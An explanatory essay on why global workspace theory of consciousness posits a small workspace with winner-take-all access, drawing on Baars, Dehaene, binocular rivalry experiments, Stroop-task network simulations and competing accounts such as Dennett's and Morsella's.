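# Why global workspace theory needs capacity limits and winner-take-all access

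## What a global workspace is, and three reasons for keeping it small

Global workspace theory is a scientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the mind consists largely of specialists, which are processes that each handle one kind of information, mostly on their own and without consciousness. One recognises faces, another works out the grammar of a sentence, another keeps the body upright, and they can all run at the same time. A global workspace connects them. It is a shared store whose current content is available to many specialists at once. A content becomes conscious when it enters this store and is broadcast, meaning sent from there to all or most of the specialists.

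The psychologist Bernard Baars gave the theory its first book-length statement in *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988). From the late 1990s, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues rebuilt it as a theory about neurons. Both versions also claim that the workspace is small and that contents have to compete for it. It is easy to see why broadcasting is useful but harder to see why a small workspace would be, and theorists have given several different reasons.

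In *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, the opening lecture of a course at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) uses the example of a dashboard's low-fuel light. The car's electronics detect that the tank is nearly empty and turn on the light, but an ordinary car does nothing else with that information. A driver who notices the light can change her route, mention it to a passenger, work out whether she can afford a full tank, and remember next week that she nearly ran out. The information is now available to route planning, speech, arithmetic and memory, none of which is specific to fuel.

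### Experts and a blackboard

Baars pictures an auditorium full of experts facing a problem none of them can solve alone. Each expert speaks a private jargon, and nobody knows in advance whose knowledge will matter. So they share a large blackboard that anyone can read, and whoever understands a message, or part of one, can react. The board has no room for everything the experts want to write, and many of their messages would contradict each other, so they compete for the board and also band together to post joint messages. Nobody chairs the meeting, and Baars insists that the workspace resembles a broadcasting station rather than a government.

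He suggests one way the competition could work. Each candidate message has a number, called its activation, which specialists raise or lower. A message fades from the workspace if its activation drops too low or if a rival gathers more. His example is the children's rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". Speech has no gaps between most words, so "I scream" and "ice cream" can sound the same, and a vocabulary specialist cannot choose between them. Grammar settles the choice, because a subject and a verb are likely at the start of the sentence and a noun is likely after "for".

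Engineers had already built something like this. Hearsay, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s, had separate components for things such as sound, grammar and meaning, which posted hypotheses to a common store. It could recognize almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in a normally noisy room. According to Baars, the team then improved the acoustic component so much that it could solve problems that had previously required the others as well. The successor program, Harpy, did the same job without the shared store. Baars compares this to a skill that becomes automatic with practice. A workspace is slow and takes a lot of resources, and on his account it is worth using for problems that are new, noisy or ambiguous, until one specialist can handle them alone.

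### The version in neurons

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, replace the blackboard with a population of "workspace neurons". These cells are especially dense at the front of the brain, and their long fibres connect distant circuits for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. When a face appears and activates a specialist, workspace neurons can send back signals that amplify the specialist's activity, which in turn keeps the workspace neurons active. If this loop lasts long enough (Dehaene and Naccache suggest at least about a tenth of a second), the face becomes available to all the connected circuits. If the loop doesn't form, the specialist's activity dies away.

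Information can affect behaviour without entering the workspace. In an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, volunteers judged whether a number on a screen was larger or smaller than five. Just before it appeared, the experimenters flashed another number, so briefly and so closely surrounded by other stimuli that the volunteers did not consciously see it. The hidden number still sped up their answers, and it did so more when it was closer in value to the visible one. It also produced measurable activity in the motor cortex before the main response. So recognising a digit, comparing it with five and preparing a hand movement can all happen outside the workspace.

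In the neuronal version, a content stays in the circuit that represents it, and the workspace makes it available from there. There is no chairman here either, and no inner screen on which contents appear. This version adds a mechanism for exclusion, in which one subset of workspace neurons suddenly becomes active, amplifies itself and inhibits the rest (later papers call this ignition). In Baars's auditorium, messages exclude each other mainly because they conflict, whereas inhibition between groups of neurons would keep a rival out whether or not it conflicted with the current content, unless the two joined the same coalition.

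### Capacity, winning and taking turns

Dehaene sums up the current theory by saying that a person can consciously process only one mental object at a time, and that any other has to wait. This combines three claims, and some could be true without the others.

A capacity limit means that the workspace holds at most K contents at any moment, where K might be one, four or forty. Under winner-take-all access, one candidate enters whole and its rivals stay out entirely. A serial stage handles items one after another, and it forms a serial bottleneck if the stages before and after it work in parallel.

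A capacity limit need not produce a single winner. A store with four slots has a strict limit (K = 4), but it can hold all four digits of a door code at once, so no digit wins and none has to take turns. Even a limit of one need not produce a winner. A thermostat that averages the readings of ten thermometers passes on a single number, which may match none of the readings.

Baars raises the opposite case, a winner without an obviously small capacity, as an objection to his own view. A spectator in a football stadium seems to be conscious of the players, the pitch and thousands of cheering fans all at once. He replies that the parts of the scene help to predict one another. People shown small unrelated objects can judge the number at a glance only up to about four to six. He adds that the eyes sample even a coherent scene piece by piece, so the spectator may have less of it in mind at any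 instant than she thinks. But if an organised scene does count as one content, a single interpretation can win outright and bring a great deal of detail with it. K is then either one or very large, depending on whether we count interpretations or details, and a claim about the limit is hard to test until its author says which.

Winner-take-all access doesn't need a centre, either. In a British general election, each constituency elects one member and the runners-up get nothing, but hundreds of these contests take place on the same day. Baars describes a different arrangement, in which each expert has a megaphone loud enough for the whole auditorium, and the megaphones are wired so that turning one on turns all the others off. This arrangement has no store, but only one expert can address the room at a time, and Baars regards it as equivalent to the blackboard. Unlike the election, it has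 a single contest that covers the whole system.

Seriality does not prove that a process involves competition or a small store. A car ferry makes one crossing after another, but it can carry a hundred cars each time and may have room for every car that arrives, so none has to compete for a place. Baars himself points out that unconscious specialists must also work in sequence whenever one step needs the result of the step before.

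In his theory, he derives two of the properties, seriality and limited capacity, from a fourth, internal consistency. A message that immediately met powerful competition could not stay on the blackboard, so any message that stays must be coherent. Messages that cannot merge into one must therefore appear one after another, and messages that do not fit with what is already there must stay off. The argument for seriality looks sound for messages that contradict each other, but I think the argument for limited capacity is weaker, or at least needs more support.

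Baars writes that the workspace must exclude "irrelevant or contradictory" messages, but a consistency requirement excludes only the contradictory ones. For example, the hum of a fridge and the colour of a wall do not contradict each other, so consistency gives no reason to keep either out.

He is also less committed to the idea that the workspace admits only one message at a time than later summaries suggest. He finds it difficult to say whether two consistent messages could get in during a single cycle of the workspace, roughly a tenth of a second, and assumes that they cannot "for the sake of simplicity". On that assumption, the impression of experiencing several things together would come from rapid switching, which people notice only in retrospect. He says that conscious events are plainly serial over seconds, but that it is hard to be sure over milliseconds.

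### Why so narrow?

The brain seems to have plenty of capacity. It has billions of neurons, each with up to thousands of connections, and most of them are active at the same time. Yet Baars (1997) points out in *In the Theatre of Consciousness* that people can keep only about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, and about four if they cannot rehearse them. Someone who hears two stories at once, one in each ear, can follow only one. In his 1988 book, Baars asks why nobody can consciously read one book, write another, talk to a friend and enjoy a fine meal all at the same time. He doesn't think having only two hands and one mouth is a sufficient answer, because it leaves open why animals with such brains never evolved more of either.

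Baars suspects that the workspace's limited capacity is a drawback with a hidden benefit, much as the ancestors of whales lost their legs and became better swimmers. The alternative is that the limit has no benefit and is a by-product of something else, such as machinery that two tasks have to share.

According to Baars, the brain gets access to nearly all of itself in return. His most striking evidence is from biofeedback, where people who heard the electrical activity of a single motor neuron over headphones learned within half an hour to make it fire in drumrolls, with no idea how they did it. This suggests that a conscious signal can reach very remote parts of the nervous system, which supports the value of broadcasting. But a workspace that broadcast more at once might have given the same access, so an argument for keeping it small has to identify a benefit that would disappear if more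 got through.

### What the narrowness might buy

Coherence is the benefit closest to Baars's own argument. He writes that if he had to pick one premier function of consciousness, it would be combining many sources of knowledge into a single coherent experience. Most words have several meanings, and a small piece of a picture or sound tends to fit more than one interpretation. If the workspace broadcast two incompatible readings together, some specialists might act on one and some on the other. This risk is a reason for winner-take-all access among contradictory readings, but not for excluding compatible ones. The argument would lose its force if specialists could agree on a reading among themselves before anything reached the workspace. Baars allows that direct channels between specialists might have dealt with the ice-cream sentence, but he thinks a workspace is better when nobody can tell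 beforehand which specialist will be relevant.

Dehaene and Naccache put more weight on conflicts between specialists. They tentatively propose that people need consciousness to suppress a routine response and replace it with a new strategy. A practised reader can hardly help reading a word, even when her task is to do something else with it, and then two specialists produce different answers. In a 1998 computer simulation by Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, workspace neurons amplify the specialist that the task requires and suppress the other. The conflict must end with one winner, because a person can say only one word at a time. But if two specialists could resolve it by inhibiting each other directly, or by a fixed order of priority, a small workspace would be unnecessary for this purpose.

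The last proposed reason, also from Baars, is coordination. He compares a broadcast to an appeal for a lost child that goes out to a whole city, where only the people who know something respond. He argues that there is only one "system as a whole", so if all its parts must be able to receive the same message, only one message can go out at a time. This would explain why even the fridge and the wall have to take turns. But the argument needs an extra premise, that each part can receive only one message at once, because a board with four slots is as public as a board with one. This case for a small workspace would fail if specialists cooperated just as well with several messages in circulation, or with private connections between the parts that need each other.

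## Ambiguous figures and binocular rivalry: one coherent interpretation

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that doesn't show which of two square faces is nearer. People see one face in front for a while and then the other. They never see a cube in which two corners of the same face lie at different depths. Baars takes such figures as evidence that conscious contents are always internally consistent, and he starts his case for competition from that claim.

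Unconscious specialists, by contrast, can contradict each other without causing trouble. According to experiments that Baars cites, when someone hears an ambiguous word such as "book", her brain represents both meanings at once, although she is conscious of only one. Broadcasting contradictory interpretations would cause trouble because every specialist would receive both. Suppose a real wire cube hangs in front of her and her workspace broadcasts both interpretations of it. Her hand might reach for one corner as the nearest while her eyes focus on another. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) adds that mutually exclusive broadcasts tend to degrade each other. On this argument, contradictory candidates must exclude each other before the broadcast, and the workspace must broadcast the winner whole.

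Consistency in this sense applies to much more than line drawings. Baars describes a room that Adelbert Ames built with trapezoidal walls, so that it looks rectangular from where the viewer sits. A person who walks along the far wall seems to grow and shrink, because no consistent percept can combine a rectangular room with a person of constant height. If the viewer then throws a ping-pong ball at the wall, the room starts to look crooked and the person seems to stay the same size.

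### Why the corners cannot choose separately

Imagine that eight specialists each handle one corner of the Necker cube. Each decides by itself, with equal chances, which of the two possible cubes its corner belongs to. The first corner can take either reading, and every other corner then has one chance in two of matching it. With k corners, the probability that the whole is coherent is

2 × (1/2)^k

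where the 2 counts the two coherent cubes. This gives 1/8 for the four corners of one face and 1/128 for all eight corners. A viewer whose corners settled separately would see a proper cube less than 1% of the time.

Even with better evidence at each corner, the interpretations would often conflict. If shading favoured one reading, and each corner were interpreted separately and given that reading nine times out of ten, all eight would agree only about 43% of the time. Any system that chooses the parts of a whole separately has this problem, including a language model that chose all the words of a sentence at once.

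So the corners need to make a joint choice. A small central stage could provide one by taking the two complete cubes as candidates and admitting only one. But the corners could also reach agreement by exchanging signals with their neighbours, the three corners to which each is joined by an edge. Suppose that at each step, a randomly chosen corner copies the reading of a random neighbour. From any mixture of readings, some sequence of copies leads to full agreement, and once all eight corners agree, further copying changes nothing. Given enough time, the network is therefore certain to reach a coherent cube, although no part of it ever holds the whole cube.

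This doesn't work with every rule. Suppose each corner instead adopts the majority reading among its three neighbours, and the four corners of one face have settled on one reading while the four opposite corners have settled on the other. Every corner then has two neighbours that agree with it and one that disagrees, so none changes and the patchwork is permanent. Random disturbances or a few longer connections could break the deadlock, and a central stage that compared only complete cubes would never get into it. Still, coherence requires interaction among the corners, and a workspace is only one way to arrange that.

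### Two eyes and two images

Binocular rivalry lets experimenters study such a choice in a living brain. They show a different image to each eye, such as a face to one and a starburst to the other. The viewer usually sees the face for a few seconds, then the starburst, then the face again, though neither image changes. With practice she can influence the rate of switching, but she can't keep seeing one image for as long as she likes.

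In binocular rivalry, the competition can be between patterns rather than between eyes. This matters because rivalry would tell us little about coherence if one eye were simply suppressing the other. In *Single units and conscious vision*, Logothetis (1998) reports an experiment in which he and his colleagues showed a left-tilted grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) to one eye and a right-tilted grating to the other, and swapped the two every 333 milliseconds. If one eye were suppressing the other, viewers should have seen the stripes change direction at each swap. Instead, they saw one orientation for about 2.2 seconds on average, so the visible pattern stayed the same through more than six swaps between the eyes.

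Coherence can affect which pieces of an image win together, so a pattern can win even when neither eye sees all of it. *On the Art of Binocular Rivalry* describes an experiment in which a monkey's face competed with text on a jungle scene. In one version, the experimenters cut up both pictures and gave each eye a patchwork of the two. Viewers still saw the complete face or the complete text some of the time, so their brains must have combined pieces from both eyes. In a similar experiment that Logothetis describes, each eye received a mixture of black and white dots, and volunteers saw all black or all white dots more than a third of the time.

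Logothetis also describes contrary evidence. When experimenters move a suppressed image into the currently dominant eye, it becomes visible at once, which suggests that the eye matters too. Rivalry probably involves more than one kind of competition, and the argument from consistency requires only that coherence helps decide the outcome.

### Where the brain settles it

The images do not change during rivalry, so a neuron whose activity rises and falls with the percept cannot be responding to the stimulus alone. In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, Leopold and Logothetis (1996) looked for such neurons in the early visual areas of monkeys. In *The role of temporal cortical areas in perceptual organization*, Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997) did the same in the temporal lobe, where many neurons respond to whole objects such as faces.

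In the temporal lobe experiment, the monkeys learned to pull a left lever for a sunburst pattern and a right lever for other pictures, such as people, animals and man-made objects. They learned to pull neither lever for a blend of the two. The experimenters mixed periods of rivalry with periods of unambiguous pictures to check that the monkeys were reporting accurately.

According to Logothetis's summary, about 20% of the neurons in V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, changed their activity with the percept. In V4, further along the pathway, 38% did, although about a third of these fired more when the monkey saw the pattern they normally responded to less. In the temporal areas, about 90% of the neurons followed the percept. Logothetis suggests that these areas lie beyond the stage at which the brain resolves the ambiguity.

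The recordings show a gradual increase in the proportion of neurons that follow the percept, whereas a single gate should produce a sharp jump from hardly any neurons to nearly all. Logothetis concludes that no one visual area is the site of suppression. A central stage is still possible, because feedback from a later stage could influence some of the early neurons. Logothetis leaves open whether the early neurons help to produce the percept or merely reflect a choice made higher up. *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network that predicts alternation rate* describes the location of the switch as still unresolved, partly because brain scans show that V1 activity also follows the percept.

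A losing image also keeps some of its effects. After someone stares at tilted lines, vertical lines seem to lean the other way. In experiments that Logothetis reviews, the strength of this after-effect depended on how long the pattern was on the screen, even if the viewer saw it for only part of that time. After-effects that depend on more complex analysis, such as those from spiral motion, were weaker when the pattern was hidden from awareness for part of the time. So early specialists seem to keep processing an image that the viewer does not see.

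### Taking away the lever

A monkey that reports its percept has to make a decision and prepare a movement, and some of the recorded activity might come from those processes. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, avoided this problem by putting a small spot at a different position in each eye's image. Both spots jumped every 800 milliseconds. The two monkeys had learned to keep looking at a spot but had never learned to report a percept. An animal that sees only the face generally sees only the face's spot, so its gaze shows which image it is seeing.

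The researchers recorded from two regions of the temporal lobe that specialise in faces. Among neurons that distinguished the face from the other object, 57% in one region and 73% in a later one followed the percept. Both shares are lower than the earlier 90% but still majorities, and nobody had asked the animals to report anything.

Hesse and Tsao then tried to work out what the monkey was seeing on each trial from the activity of its neurons. A simple statistical decoder was right 78% of the time on average, where guessing would give about 50%. They could also recover the suppressed image from the same cells. So contradictory information can survive even in a region that follows the conscious percept, and something, possibly a workspace, still has to ensure that the rest of the brain acts on the dominant image.

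In a preliminary test of the method, six human volunteers followed the spots with their eyes and pressed buttons to report what they saw. Gaze and button presses agreed on 93% of trials on average, so both responses usually reflected the same image, as the consistency argument would predict. However, suppression in the visual cortex could explain this without a workspace, because a viewer who cannot see the second spot has only one spot to follow.

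The neuronal version of the theory places many workspace neurons in the front of the brain, but the evidence from there is divided. Hesse and Tsao describe a brain-scanning study by Frässle and colleagues (2014), who inferred the percept from pupil size and reflexive eye movements. Many of the changes in frontal activity disappeared when volunteers did not have to report what they saw. By contrast, Baars and colleagues cite recordings by Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2012), in which most of the neurons sampled in the monkey lateral prefrontal cortex followed the percept. In that experiment, a new image reliably suppressed one already shown to the other eye, so the experimenters knew in advance which image would win. Frontal neurons may well receive the winning image, but neither study shows that they determine which image wins.

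### Mixtures and impossible objects

In binocular rivalry, one image doesn't always suppress the other completely. With large images, viewers often see a mosaic of pieces from both. At very low contrast, two gratings can merge into a stable plaid. If one grating has much finer stripes than the other, viewers may see one transparent surface in front of another.

Baars can explain the plaid and the transparent surfaces with little difficulty, since each is a coherent scene that includes both inputs. The mosaic is harder for him to explain because it looks like the result of many local contests, each with its own winner. It resembles the deadlock in which two faces of the Necker cube settle on different readings. Logothetis reports that near the centre of gaze each contest covers only about a quarter of a degree of the visual field. When his group used separate dots, spaced so that neighbouring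 contests interfered less, volunteers saw one complete set or the other about 80% of the time. This suggests that a second process groups the local winners into a whole, though not always successfully.

A defender of the workspace could say that the mosaic is one consistent content, like a collage. But this makes the claim of coherence much weaker, because if a patchwork of two incompatible pictures counts as coherent, it is hard to think of a percept that would not.

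Impossible figures raise a similar worry. The "Devil's Pitchfork" appears to have three round prongs at one end and two square ones at the other, and no solid object could match the drawing. Yet people can look at it and see that something is wrong. Baars replies that the experience changes as the eye travels around the figure, so each glimpse is consistent even though the glimpses do not fit together. This is plausible for a figure whose parts lie far apart. But it limits the claim of consistency to what a person takes in at one moment, and his workspace cycle lasts only about a tenth of a second. A viewer who reports a contradiction could always have switched between two consistent contents too fast to notice. To test the claim, experimenters would need to measure what is conscious within a single cycle, independently of what the viewer remembers a second later.

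### Could patterns compete unseen?

The argument would face a more direct challenge if patterns could compete without anyone seeing them. Imagine showing a viewer's left eye coloured stripes in one orientation and her right eye stripes in another, with both sets flickering so fast that each looks like a uniform patch. She would notice no conflict, but suppose her brain's response to each set still weakened when the other was present.

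In that case, contradictory patterns could start to exclude each other without either becoming conscious. *Spatial processing in binocular rivalry* (Thangaraj, Vattikuti and Chow, 2012) describes computer models of how this could work, in which groups of neurons inhibit each other. Depending on the strength of the inhibition, one group wins permanently, the groups take turns, or both stay active at a reduced level. The groups compete through the connections between them, so the competition doesn't need a separate store.

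Workspace theorists could accept such a result. They have never claimed that the workspace settles every conflict, and interactions among a few neighbouring neurons could resolve one as simple as the orientation of some stripes. Baars's theory also requires contradictory candidates to compete before one enters the workspace. But the more conflicts specialist processors resolve beforehand, the less need there is for a consistency rule at the entrance to the workspace.

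### Does there have to be a final version?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett questions whether the brain needs a single authoritative interpretation. According to his multiple drafts view, set out in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), specialists reach their judgements at different places and times and continue to revise them in parallel. No definite point in this process separates unconscious contents from conscious ones. A question or a need to act fixes one draft for that purpose, and the same question asked slightly earlier or later might have fixed a different one. Once a specialist has judged a corner to be near, the brain doesn't need to present that judgement again to an inner audience.

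In one of Dennett's main examples, a red spot flashes, followed by a green spot a short distance away, and people report seeing a single spot that moved and turned green on the way. The brain had no information about the green spot before the second flash. Perhaps it delayed the whole experience until then, or perhaps it revised the memory of an experience that had already happened. Dennett argues that over such short intervals there is no fact about which of these happened.

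Dennett's view fits some of the rivalry findings well. The influence of the percept grows gradually across the visual system, and the losing image remains available in the temporal lobe. His view has more trouble explaining why the winner is so stable. During rivalry, one image can last for several seconds, with gaze and button presses both indicating the same image. Dennett can reply that drafts influence each other until one dominates, like the corners of the cube copying their neighbours. He later compared consciousness to fame, which a content gains through lasting influence on the rest of the brain. Fame is also competitive, so he is close to Baars on this point. But he denies that a content has to arrive at a particular place or cross a definite threshold to become conscious.

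### What a shared stage could add

Local exchange works best when the parts that have to agree are already connected. Neighbouring patches of the visual field are always relevant to each other, so it makes sense for a brain to have permanent links between them. But in the Ames room, the way a ping-pong ball bounces changes how the viewer sees the walls and a person's height, and it would be surprising if the brain had evolved a special connection for that combination.

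Linking every pair in a group of 100 specialists would take 4,950 connections, whereas linking each one to a common store would take only 100. Specialists could use fewer direct links if they relayed messages, but many would then have to pass on information they could not interpret. This supports Baars's view that a workspace is most useful when it is impossible to predict which specialist's knowledge will matter.

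This is a reason for the store to be shared, but much less clearly a reason for it to be small. Vision can maintain two images side by side. According to Thangaraj and colleagues, rivalry occurs only when the two images fall on the same part of the visual field. When they are apart, each somewhat reduces the response to the other, but neither has to disappear.

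## The Stroop task: settling a conflict between specialists

Because people can say only one word at a time, the Stroop task can make two specialists compete for control of speech. A volunteer sees the word "red" in green letters and has to name the colour of the letters. Her colour specialist supplies "green", while her reading specialist supplies "red", because she can hardly look at the word without reading it. She usually answers correctly, but more slowly than if the green letters spelled a neutral word such as "house". According to *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, people who have to read the word instead are no slower when its letters are in a conflicting colour.

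The argument from conflict starts from cases like this, where a body can do only one of two incompatible things, so something has to arbitrate. If each specialist controlled the mouth directly, the volunteer might say half of each word, or nothing. Workspace theorists propose that the workspace arbitrates, since it can reach both specialists and let only one through.

### Four words and four colours

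Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, built a small simulated network that learns the Stroop task. Four of its input units represent colour words, four represent ink colours, and four output units represent colour names. Each word unit and each colour unit connects directly to the matching name. The connections from words are stronger, because people read words much more often than they name colours. The naming units inhibit each other, so the unit with the strongest input suppresses the others.

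The network also has a population of workspace units, which excite each other and exchange signals with the specialists. A signal from the workspace multiplies whatever input a specialist unit is already receiving:

activity = sigmoid(input × F(workspace signal))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. F equals 1 when the workspace sends no signal, rises towards 2 as the signal becomes more positive, and falls towards 0 as it becomes more negative.

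If we ignore the sigmoid, and the word pathway delivers an input of 3 and the colour pathway an input of 2, the word wins without the workspace. If F is 1.5 for the colour and 0.5 for the word, the colour wins by 3 to 1.5. Amplifying the colour alone would fail if the word signal were more than twice as strong, because F never exceeds 2. Suppressing the word has no such limit, and the workspace units in the simulation learned to do both.

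Earlier simulations of the task contained units that already represented the right rule, but this network had to find the rule using a reward signal of +1 after a correct answer and −1 after an error. The reward gradually changed the connections between units. An error also temporarily halved the strength of the connections between workspace units that had been active together, which tended to break up the failed pattern of activity so that another could form.

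A second signal, vigilance, controlled how readily the workspace units became active. It fell by 10% after each correct answer, and after an error it jumped halfway to its maximum of 1. If vigilance was at 0.2, one error would raise it to 0.6, and it would take ten or eleven correct answers in a row to bring it back to about 0.2.

### Effort, practice and mistakes

In a run of 200 trials, Dehaene and colleagues introduced the Stroop task without warning after trial 20. The network kept reading the words and made a series of errors. Vigilance rose, and the workspace units formed one pattern after another, partly at random. After about 30 trials of this search, they settled into a pattern that amplified the colour and suppressed the word. When the researchers repeated the simulation with different starting connections, the network always reached such a pattern within about 5 to 50 trials.

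Correct answers then depended on the workspace for a while. Its activity stayed high even on the occasional trial where word and ink agreed. Any lapse in this activity led immediately to an error, and each error brought the activity back strongly. Meanwhile, learning strengthened the connections from colours to names and weakened those from words. The network produced longer and longer runs of correct answers without the workspace, until workspace activity disappeared.

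Dehaene and colleagues point out that two regions at the front of the human brain, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, behave in much the same way. Both are active during the Stroop task, become less active with practice and recover when something new happens, and the anterior cingulate also responds to errors. This is encouraging, but it isn't specific to a workspace. *A neural network model of mathematics anxiety* describes a different explanation of anterior cingulate activity, from Botvinick and colleagues. In their simulations, a unit measures how strongly incompatible responses are simultaneously active, and the network uses this measure to adjust its control on later trials. Such a unit would also respond to difficulty and to many errors, but it doesn't broadcast any information about words or colours.

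### Which part of the network settles the conflict?

The same network also performed the reverse task, reading the word and ignoring a conflicting ink colour. The specialists conflicted just as much, but the network did not need the workspace, because the word pathway was stronger and the naming units quickly suppressed the weaker response. After enough practice, the network could also name a conflicting ink colour without the workspace. It therefore needed the workspace only when the wrong response would otherwise have won, not whenever specialists conflicted.

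Even then, "red" and "green" competed at the naming units, not for entry to the workspace. The workspace pattern acted more like a rule that biased this competition. The article on dopamine describes another simulation, in which a layer of simulated prefrontal units holds the current task, "word reading" or "colour naming", and strengthens the matching pathway, which is enough to overcome the habit of reading.

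An even simpler system can produce the slowing that makes the task famous. In *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025) linked a network map for meanings to one for words. Their model answered 84.2% of trials correctly and was slower and less accurate when the word and colour did not match. They attribute the effect to a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

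Dehaene and colleagues wired their workspace so that only one pattern could be active at a time, and they did not test a version that allowed two. The example with inputs of 3 and 2 suggests why two might cause trouble. If the rules "name the ink" and "read the word" were both active and each doubled its own pathway, the word would win by 6 to 4, and the volunteer would again read the word instead of naming the ink. But a rule for her foot, such as "press the pedal when you hear a tone", would not affect that contest. The argument therefore supports excluding rival rules for the same muscles, which is a much weaker requirement than allowing only one content in the whole system.

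Even ordinary colour naming, which involves no conflict, required workspace activity when the network had to answer after the input had disappeared. The loop between workspace and specialist kept the colour available until then.

### A puppet and a hot dish

In *The Function of Phenomenal States* (2005), the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella agrees that the brain settles many conflicts unconsciously, and he tries to identify those it cannot. He begins with conflicts within perception. At a ventriloquist's show, the voice comes from the performer's closed mouth while the puppet's mouth moves, and the audience hears the puppet speak. In the McGurk effect, someone who watches a speaker mouth "ga" while a recording plays "ba" hears "da". Morsella also includes binocular rivalry. In all these cases, people experience the outcome without being aware of how the brain reached it.

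By contrast, someone carrying a painfully hot dish to the table feels both the urge to drop it and the wish to save the dinner. She can keep her fingers closed, at least for a while, but she cannot switch off the pain by reminding herself what the dinner cost. Similarly, a swimmer trapped under ice feels a desperate urge to breathe, although breathing would drown him.

Morsella explains the difference by dividing the mind into a few large response systems, each with its own concern. One works out how to carry out physical actions, while others deal with damage to the body or the need for air, food or water. Each system combines information from several senses unconsciously. But different systems can prompt incompatible movements of the skeletal muscles, the muscles people can control at will. He proposes that the outputs of these systems can influence action jointly only if they are conscious.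 To predict which systems have conscious outputs, he adds the principle of parallel responses into skeletal muscle, or PRISM. According to PRISM, people are conscious of a system's tendencies if those tendencies could ever conflict with plans for the skeletal muscles.

The principle fits a range of cases. The pupil reflex is complex enough to keep both pupils the same size when light reaches only one eye, but it uses smooth muscle and people are unaware of it. During digestion, people are aware of chewing, which uses skeletal muscle, but not of the stomach's movements. The Stroop task fits less clearly. Both of its responses use the muscles of speech, but neither comes from a bodily need, whereas most of the basic conflicts on which Morsella builds his theory involve such a need.

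These examples show a correlation, but they may not show that consciousness has a function. Rosenthal (2008) objects that Morsella, among others, overlooks the difference between a conscious creature and a conscious mental state. Being awake helps a person carry a hot dish, but her urge to drop it may not have to be conscious to affect her hand, since people who are awake have many thoughts and desires that are not conscious.

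Even if Morsella is right, his theory fits badly with a workspace that admits one content at a time. The person with the dish is aware of both urges, and on Morsella's account the urges must be conscious to interact. He adds that people observe the resolution only in their own behavior and are not conscious of whatever represents it. So both urges are conscious at once, and one wins later, before the muscles act. Baars could reply that the urges alternate too quickly for the person to notice. But then something outside the workspace would have to preserve each urge while the other was in it, and the two could interact there instead.

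### Is the bottleneck in action?

If conflicts become unavoidable only at the muscles, the limit may belong to action rather than consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Broadbent's influential 1958 theory compared the brain to a telephone exchange. In his theory, a large-capacity system passed information to one with a much smaller capacity, and psychologists spent decades trying to find where the two met. In 1987, Alan Allport proposed an alternative called selection for action. Someone reaching into a bowl of fruit can see all the apples, but the position and size of just one must guide her fingers. Her brain therefore has to keep the other apples from guiding her hand, and would have to even if its capacity were unlimited.

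*Imagine No Resources* (2026) finds that theories that assume limited capacity give few satisfactory reasons why it should be limited at all. A talk in MathPsych's *Computational theories of attention in decision making* (2026) describes attention as a process of choice that strengthens or weakens some signals by multiplying them, much as F does in the 1998 simulation.

Two specialists may even disagree indefinitely if they control different muscles. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on research into a language model, that visual illusions affect what people see and report but not necessarily how they move. For instance, a disc looks larger among small discs, but a person reaching for it may still open their fingers to roughly its true size. Speech would then be based on one estimate and the hand's movement on another,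 so the conflict would not need to be settled. Morsella considers the evidence for such splits too controversial to rely on.

When behaviours do need the same muscles, a structure that broadcasts nothing could choose between them. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) propose in *The basal ganglia* that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do this. They imagine an animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, which measures its urgency, and the most salient behaviour controls the muscles. Winner-take-all selection helps because even a slight lead in salience produces a quick, clear decision, and the losing behaviours do not distort the winner's movements. The winner also needs extra support once it is in control. Otherwise, an animal that was about equally hungry and thirsty might take one bite, become slightly less hungry,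 turn to the water for one sip, and turn back again.

The behaviours could instead inhibit each other directly, but a central selector needs fewer connections, much as a common store does. Direct inhibition among n behaviours requires n(n − 1) one-way connections, while a selector requires only 2n. For 20 behaviours, that is 380 connections compared with 40. Engineers have also used a fixed order of priority in mobile robots. This can work, but it becomes hard to design as the number of behaviours grows.

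So there is a good case for a central stage with winner-take-all access, but a global workspace would also have to broadcast information. A selector only needs to compare how urgent the behaviours are, release one and inhibit the others. It doesn't need to receive a picture of the food or send it to memory and speech. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia also settle competition for cognitive resources, so they could control entry to a workspace, but they would then settle the competition before the broadcast.

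### Conflicts with a hidden word

The experiment with hidden numbers shows that the brain can resolve some conflicts between responses unconsciously. On some trials, the hidden number was larger than five and the visible one smaller, or the reverse, so the two required opposite responses. Volunteers responded more slowly on these trials. The hidden number had evidently interfered with their response, and they had overcome the interference without knowing there was a conflict.

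Dehaene and Naccache can accept this, because they claim that consciousness is necessary only for certain tasks, including those that combine mental operations in a new way. Their 2001 paper cites an experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz (1995) in support. Volunteers classified strings of characters as red or green, and the word "red" or "green" appeared just before each string. In the crucial condition, the word named the wrong colour on 75% of trials, so it helped to expect red after seeing "green". Volunteers learned to exploit this when the word was visible, and responded faster when word and colour disagreed. When a mask hid the word, they responded faster when the two agreed, as in the ordinary Stroop task.

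So the hidden word could influence the volunteers' responses, but they could not use it in a strategy that went against their reading habit. This fits the simulation well, since the network needed the workspace to override word reading until practice had changed its connections. The evidence is not decisive, because a mask also cuts short the processing of a word, and the hidden words may have produced too weak a signal to support a strategy.

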